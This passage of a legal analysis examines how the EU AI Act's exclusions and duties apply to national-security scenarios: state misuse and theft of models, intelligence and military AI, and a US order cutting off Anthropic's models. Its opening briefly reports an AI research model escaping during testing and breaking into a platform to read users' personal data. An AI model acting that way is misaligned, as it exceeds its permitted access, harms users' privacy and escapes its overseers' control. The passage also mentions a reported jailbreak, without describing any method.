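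The answer is stronger for models that a company later releases. The provider must test these models before release, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 114 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risks* specifies evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Providers must also report serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*. The Code, too, covers the whole life of a model, including its development.

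These duties can coexist with Article 2(8). Its exclusion may mean that an escape during testing is not in itself a breach of the Act. But once the model is on the market, its provider must have assessed the risk properly, which it could hardly do while ignoring an escape. The Commission could also ask whether the incident revealed dangers in the company's other public models. Its reported questions about changes in risk assessment fit this approach, which would not require it to punish the experiment itself.

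Much therefore depends on which models were involved. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". She argues that the Act may still apply to models that a company never releases.

A company that uses a model only for its own work does not seem to place it on the market, since that normally means supplying it to someone else. But under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this includes systems for the provider's own use, and that companies usually have to turn their internal models into systems to do much work with them.

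Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes. The law firm Weil reads it, together with the Commission's guidelines, as leaving internal use outside the Act if no product or service the company provides depends on the model and its use does not affect people's rights. A service might depend on a model that tests customers' software for security flaws, even if customers never use the model directly. A model that broke into a platform and read users' personal data would affect their rights, although the company could argue that its internal process was a test and the break-in was an accident.

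Location causes a further difficulty. The Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", so an American company that uses a model only at its headquarters in California does not meet the definition. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in the EU used the system or its output. Even so, regulating the model this way relies heavily on a recital, because Article 2(1) applies the rules for general-purpose models only to providers who place them on the market.

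The Commission therefore has a good case for questioning the companies about models they have released, but a less certain case for regulating a model they never released. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, according to Euractiv. A careful company might report an incident just in case, so the notification does not show that OpenAI accepts that the Act covers every model involved.

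Published accounts of the dispute concern research and internal use, and none mentions a company or government relying on national security. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to the public, so they could hardly argue that their products serve exclusively military or national security purposes. The research exclusions, unlike Article 2(3), also expressly cover models.

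## Which threats involving states does the Act cover, and which does it leave out?

A foreign government can use an AI model to attack Europe, but governments also buy such models and sometimes decide who else may use them. The AI Act puts its duties on those who make, sell or use AI, so it can do a good deal about the dangers when a company can reduce them, but very little when only a government can.

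### A hostile state misuses a public model

A foreign intelligence service might open chatbot accounts under fake company names and use them to look for flaws in the software that runs European waterworks. An attack on the water supply would disrupt an essential public service, so the danger concerns public security. Concrete evidence of such a plan would make it a national security threat as well. Article 3(65) does not distinguish between attackers, so the provider has to assess the risk whether the attacker might be a gang or a government.

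The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, supports this reading. It treats misuse of models for cyber-attacks as a systemic risk under the Act, and warns that advanced capabilities could soon be "weaponised against our critical infrastructure and our society". In a footnote, it gives biology as another area where misuse could endanger "public health and public security". The plan does not bind the Court of Justice, but the Commission enforces the rules on models and evidently does not regard these dangers as purely national matters.

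The exclusion in Article 2(3) does not exempt the provider, because the provider's duties depend on its offering the chatbot to the public. The exclusion's second subparagraph is not limited to Member States, so one could describe the foreign service's hacking as using a system exclusively for national security purposes, but the provider's duties would stay the same.

Testing for misuse by states differs from testing for misuse by amateurs. A state with its own weapons laboratories gains less from a chatbot's advice on chemistry than a small group would. It already has trained hackers, but a model might let the same team attack a hundred waterworks instead of three. A provider that only tests whether beginners can follow the model's instructions would miss this increase in scale. The Code of Practice requires signatories to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and a scenario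 in which an expert team carries out the attack would account for it.

The provider's safeguards have limits too. Checking customers' identities stops some criminals, but an intelligence service can set up a convincing company to pass the check. If the provider has published the model's weights, the service can run its own copy that the provider cannot monitor. The European Commission expects open models to keep closing the gap with the best closed ones, which will give more attackers access to today's most advanced capabilities.

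The AI Office also has few staff for supervision, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. They can check whether a provider took the risk seriously, but stopping a foreign intelligence service is up to the Member States' own security agencies. The EU can also impose sanctions on people and organisations behind serious cyber-attacks.

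### A hostile state steals a model

A state that steals a model's weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it unmonitored. The theft itself may injure nobody, but it makes later attacks easier. Article 55 therefore requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the infrastructure it runs on, but it does not specify which attackers the provider must be able to stop.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, each signatory to the Safety and Security chapter defines a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. It must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", but the Code does not name states.

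The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, was more specific. It asked for protection against well-resourced attackers below the level of a state, and against insiders, whether human or AI. It tied this minimum to a scale by RAND, an American research institute, and mentioned the two highest levels as further goals:

- **Level 3:** the company can probably stop organised criminals and insiders.
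- **Level 4:** it can probably stop most standard operations by the states with the strongest hackers.
- **Level 5:** it can probably stop most of the operations to which those states give top priority.

The final Code sets no minimum security level. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that providers can compare their measures against. Even the draft did not require every provider to withstand attacks by the most capable states, so the main loss is a fixed minimum that outsiders could have checked.

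Whether the final text covers top state attackers depends on the words "other expected threat actors". A provider whose model can find unknown flaws in widely used software should expect foreign intelligence services to want the model. Leaving those services out of the goal would then be hard to justify, particularly since the Code, under its own terms, should be read in a way that serves its purpose of reducing systemic risk.

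But the Code also requires measures to be proportionate, and naming an attacker does not guarantee that the measures will stop it. RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. The better view is that a provider of a leading model must plan for state attackers, but does not break the Act merely because one succeeds. The AI Office can check that planning, since the provider's report on its model must describe the goal, the measures and how they meet it.

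The Code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing it. This is sensible for general ability, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task. Article 55 has no such exemption, so a careful provider would assess the specific danger before relaxing its security.

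A foreign state might also try to buy a model, in which case EU export law matters more than the AI Act. Under the Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), sending software or technology abroad electronically counts as an export, but the EU's common list of controlled items does not include general-purpose models as such. Under the Regulation's catch-all clause, an unlisted item still needs a licence once the authorities warn the exporter that it may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter that already knows the item is meant for such weapons must notify the authorities, which decide whether the export needs a licence.

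A similar rule covers military use in countries under an arms embargo, but it defines "military end-use" mainly as building, testing or maintaining listed military equipment. Using a chatbot to plan an offensive would not clearly meet that definition. It is also uncertain how far the rules apply when a foreign customer only sends questions to a model that stays on a server in the EU. The Regulation governs exports from the EU, so it offers little protection when an American company sells access from the United States, and none when someone steals a model.

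### A Member State's intelligence service uses a public model

When an intelligence service of a Member State uses a public chatbot exclusively for national security work, the exclusion covers that use, but the provider keeps its duties for the model. The service's use is more likely to endanger fundamental rights than public security.

Constantino and van der Linden give the example of an AI tool that searches public information and wrongly flags someone as a threat. The service obtains a warrant, watches the person and builds a profile of them. In the worst case, the person is prosecuted for a crime they never committed. The AI Act does not require the service to test the tool for such mistakes or to explain them afterwards.

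National law may do so. In the Netherlands, the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 requires the services to use accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models. Constantino and van der Linden suggest that these duties may be much like those the AI Act imposes on high-risk systems, which would make a second set unnecessary. However, they doubt that every Member State has equally good rules for its services, and they criticise the AI Act for leaving people's protection to depend on where they live.

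EU data protection law covers some of what the Act leaves out. The GDPR and the directive on police data both exclude national security activities, but the Court has read such exclusions narrowly. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law applies whenever an intelligence service uses data that a private company first collected.

That goes somewhat further than *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned duties that a State imposed on telecoms companies. The company's collection and disclosure of data are easier to bring within EU law than what officers later do with the data on their own computers. EU data protection law may also offer little help to people outside the EU, who are often the targets of intelligence work.

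The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU has signed it. Under Article 3, a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international human rights law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A December 2023 draft limited the exception to "essential" national security interests, but the negotiators dropped that word.

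The convention therefore adds little here, except as a reminder of duties that States already have. The most important of these come from the European Convention on Human Rights, which, as Vogiatzoglou notes, does not exclude national security from its scope. A State may interfere with privacy to protect its security, but only if a clear law allows it and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), for example, the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's mass interception of communications violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had to authorise it.

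A judgment like that can change the law, but it comes years after the surveillance. Most people never learn that an intelligence service used AI to examine their lives, so they have no reason to go to court. The best argument for calling the exclusion a loophole is that the AI Act could have required checks before the AI was used.

Governments reply that national security is their responsibility under the Treaties, and that secret services cannot work if outsiders learn what they look for and how. Recital 24 of the Act accepts the second point. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish a surveillance tool's technical file, but a weaker reason to leave the tool untested, because an inspector with security clearance could examine it in private.

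Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society groups fear governments will stretch the exclusion to cover matters such as border control. The law does not support this, because the Court controls the meaning of "national security" and the exclusion requires an exclusively national security purpose. But a regulator may never learn of a use that a government has wrongly classified as secret.

### A company supplies a system only for military use

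If a company sells an army software that analyzes drone video and proposes targets, and both the sale and the use are exclusively military, the Act does not apply to the system. Any risk the system poses is usually not a systemic risk either, because Article 3(65) concerns general-purpose models. If the software runs on such a model, the model provider's legal position is open to dispute because the exclusion does not mention models.

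Recital 24 describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in warfare. The main treaties are the Hague Regulations of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later Protocols. They require armed forces to distinguish between civilians and combatants, and forbid attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol also requires a State to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether using it would be lawful.

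These rules address the most serious danger of the targeting software more directly than the AI Act would, because a conformity assessment cannot replace a judgment about whether a particular occupied building is a lawful target.

But the law of armed conflict has large gaps. It applies mainly during armed conflicts. It binds the parties to the conflict rather than the company that wrote the software, although individuals in the company could be guilty of war crimes. No outside body checks how a State reviews its weapons, and States disagree about whether planning software needs a review.

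Enforcement is the biggest weakness. Constantino and van der Linden observe that it comes years after the fact, if at all, and does not help the people who have already suffered. They also think AI makes it harder to establish who was responsible for an attack. But they acknowledge the argument that AI could improve military decisions, in which case refusing to use it might be irresponsible.

Defence also has internal rules. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, calls procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems "de facto mandatory". An army has strong reasons to insist on reliable equipment, since its soldiers depend on it. But the army both buys the systems and judges whether they are acceptable, and its standards may barely cover the rights of the people those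 systems monitor or target.

The EU has some influence over military AI through funding. The European Defence Fund supports research such as FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on handling cyber incidents in military networks. The fund's founding regulation bars support for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes against people. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that", so it does not supervise how armies use the results.

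The July 2026 plan goes slightly further. The European Commission intends to set up a working group on the security risks of using advanced models in defence and in critical systems with both civil and military uses. The group would include the Member States, the European Defence Agency and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It could not order a ministry to change a system, but it could spread good practice without asking governments to give up their powers.

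If the company wants to sell its targeting software to another country, a Member State decides whether to license the sale under its own arms export law and common EU criteria. These criteria include the destination country's respect for human rights and the law of armed conflict. Export licensing gives a government some control over foreign buyers, but not over its own army's use of the software.

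### A military system enters policing or civil use

If an army buys software that finds faces in drone video and later lends it to the police to identify suspects from recordings of a riot, the exclusion does not cover the police's use. Under Recital 24, the Act applies even if the change of purpose is temporary, and the body that uses the system for the new purpose is responsible for its compliance. The riot may disturb public security, but the software does not pose a systemic risk under the Act, because a face-matching tool is not a general-purpose model. The police have to follow the Act's rules for AI systems instead.

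Identifying people from recordings is normally a high-risk use, so the system needs suitable training data, technical documentation, activity records and effective human oversight. The police may be unable to show that it meets any of these requirements if the developer trained the software on classified images and never wrote the documents a civilian product needs.

Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, told Besliu that checking a system only at this stage is too late. By then, regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. Ajanovic also pointed to repeated pressure to reuse security technology, with tools made to detect terrorists later used to monitor street protests. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, warned that data gathered without consent or under battlefield conditions might not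 meet civilian standards.

These are strong objections to an easy transfer, but they do not show that the Act leaves the reused system unregulated. If the police cannot produce the evidence the Act requires, they cannot lawfully use the software. The risk is that they use it anyway, or treat the army's approval as sufficient. An army that expects to share a system later could reduce this risk by asking for civilian-standard documentation in the original contract.

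Indra, a Spanish company that leads EU-GUARDIAN, offers IndraMind for both defence operations and civil infrastructure. Products like this are not exclusively military, so the exclusion does not apply and the Act still covers them. The harder problem is knowledge or data that passes quietly from a military project into a separate civilian product. Besliu found no answer from Indra or the German company Hensoldt about what internal controls would prevent this.

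No EU institution tracks systems funded by the European Defence Fund once their projects end. Gambula thinks constitutional limits and national sovereignty make American-style central oversight impossible in the EU, but that governments could voluntarily adopt shared European standards. National sovereignty explains why the EU cannot track every military system, but it is no reason to leave a national regulator uninformed when the police receive one.

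The Act's own protection is also incomplete for now. Uuk notes that the EU has delayed key rules on high-risk systems. Even once those rules apply, the police will have exceptions. For example, they may register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The directive on police data and the Act's bans already apply, however. Officers who used the software to recognise faces live in a public square would have to meet the strict conditions in Article 5.

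### A non-EU government cuts off European access

In the other situations, the danger comes from what someone does with a model. Europe can also suffer when a foreign government stops it from using one, as happened in June 2026.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners in the United States, among them Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

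The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

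*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version, while ENISA lost its access. Two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026). By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls but still had not explained them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

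The episode lasted less than three weeks, but a hospital or grid operator that relies on a model to detect intruders could suffer serious harm in that time. If essential services came to depend on one foreign model, as Ireland's depended on imported fuel in *Campus Oil*, losing it could also be a matter of public security.

If a provider's home country ordered it to stop supplying a model to the EU, the resulting harm would probably not be a systemic risk under Article 3(65). The definition concerns risks that come from a model's high-impact capabilities, and this harm would come from the model's absence. Even if the harm were traced to those capabilities, because only the most capable models make people so dependent on them, Article 55 requires providers to reduce the risks of their models. It does not oblige them to keep supplying the EU, let alone to break their home country's law to do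 so.

The exclusion in Article 2(3) protects the powers of Member States, so it is irrelevant to the American order. The United States does not need an exception because the Act does not bind its government. The Act has no rule on guaranteed access.

If the Commission had the same worry about a jailbreak, it would have to use its powers under the AI Act. That would be slower than sending a letter, but the provider would know the legal basis and could challenge the decision before the EU courts.

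Foreign security law can also limit what the AI Office learns. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to give the Office their full reports on their models, except for information that national security laws binding on them require them to withhold. This exception also applies to the laws of countries outside the EU, so an American company could redact test results on nuclear weapons if US law required it. The Commission could still request the information under the Act, but the company would then have to break one law or the other unless the two governments reached an agreement.

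In its July 2026 plan, published a week after the controls ended, the European Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use the best models. It warns that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe will depend on systems that others can "suddenly switch off".

The plan's main response is a "Blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, due in the last quarter of 2026. It would set out criteria for which European organisations should get access, with safeguards against misuse. It should also include measures for when a company or a foreign authority withdraws access. The Commission will explore buying access jointly with Member States. It also wants European alternatives, which it expects will require hundreds of billions of euros in investment.

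The Blueprint creates no new obligations for providers. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and says the EU relies on negotiated access to American models. A contingency plan would have made the June shutdown less damaging, but the EU could not have used the Blueprint or joint buying to overrule the US government.

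Other EU laws offer only limited help. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires operators in critical sectors to plan for interruptions and manage risks from their suppliers, so a grid operator should have a fallback if its AI tool becomes unavailable. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows trade measures against a country that uses economic pressure to force a political decision on the EU or a Member State, but nothing published about the June order suggests that it had this aim.

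### The six situations compared

The answers below assume that the system or model has no other users or purposes than those described.

| Situation | Is it a public security risk? | Does the exclusion apply? | Who is responsible? | What else applies, and its main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state misuses a public model | Yes, if the attack could seriously harm the State or population; also a systemic risk if the other conditions are met | No, because the provider sells to the public | The provider for assessing and reducing the risk; Member States for stopping the attack | Sanctions, usually after an attack |
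| A hostile state steals a model | Yes, if the stolen model makes serious attacks easier | No, for a model offered to the public | The provider for adequate security; Member States for counter-espionage | The Dual-Use Regulation covers exports, not theft |
| A Member State's intelligence service uses a public model | Usually not; the main danger is to fundamental rights | Yes for the service's use, no for the provider's model | The State for its use; the provider for the model | Human rights and data protection law, often hard to enforce in secret cases; the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security |
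| A company supplies a system only for military use | Possibly, but not a systemic risk unless it involves a general-purpose model | Yes for the system; disputed for an underlying general-purpose model | The State and its armed forces; the supplier under its contract | The law of armed conflict, with weak and late enforcement |
| A military system enters policing or civil use | Possibly, but usually not a systemic risk | No, once the new use begins | The body that puts the system to its new use | Data protection law, which cannot replace missing evidence about how the system was built |
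| A non-EU government cuts off European access | Possibly, if essential services depend on the model; probably not a systemic risk | No | The foreign government for the order; operators and Member States for fallbacks | NIS2 and the planned Blueprint, neither of which can restore access |
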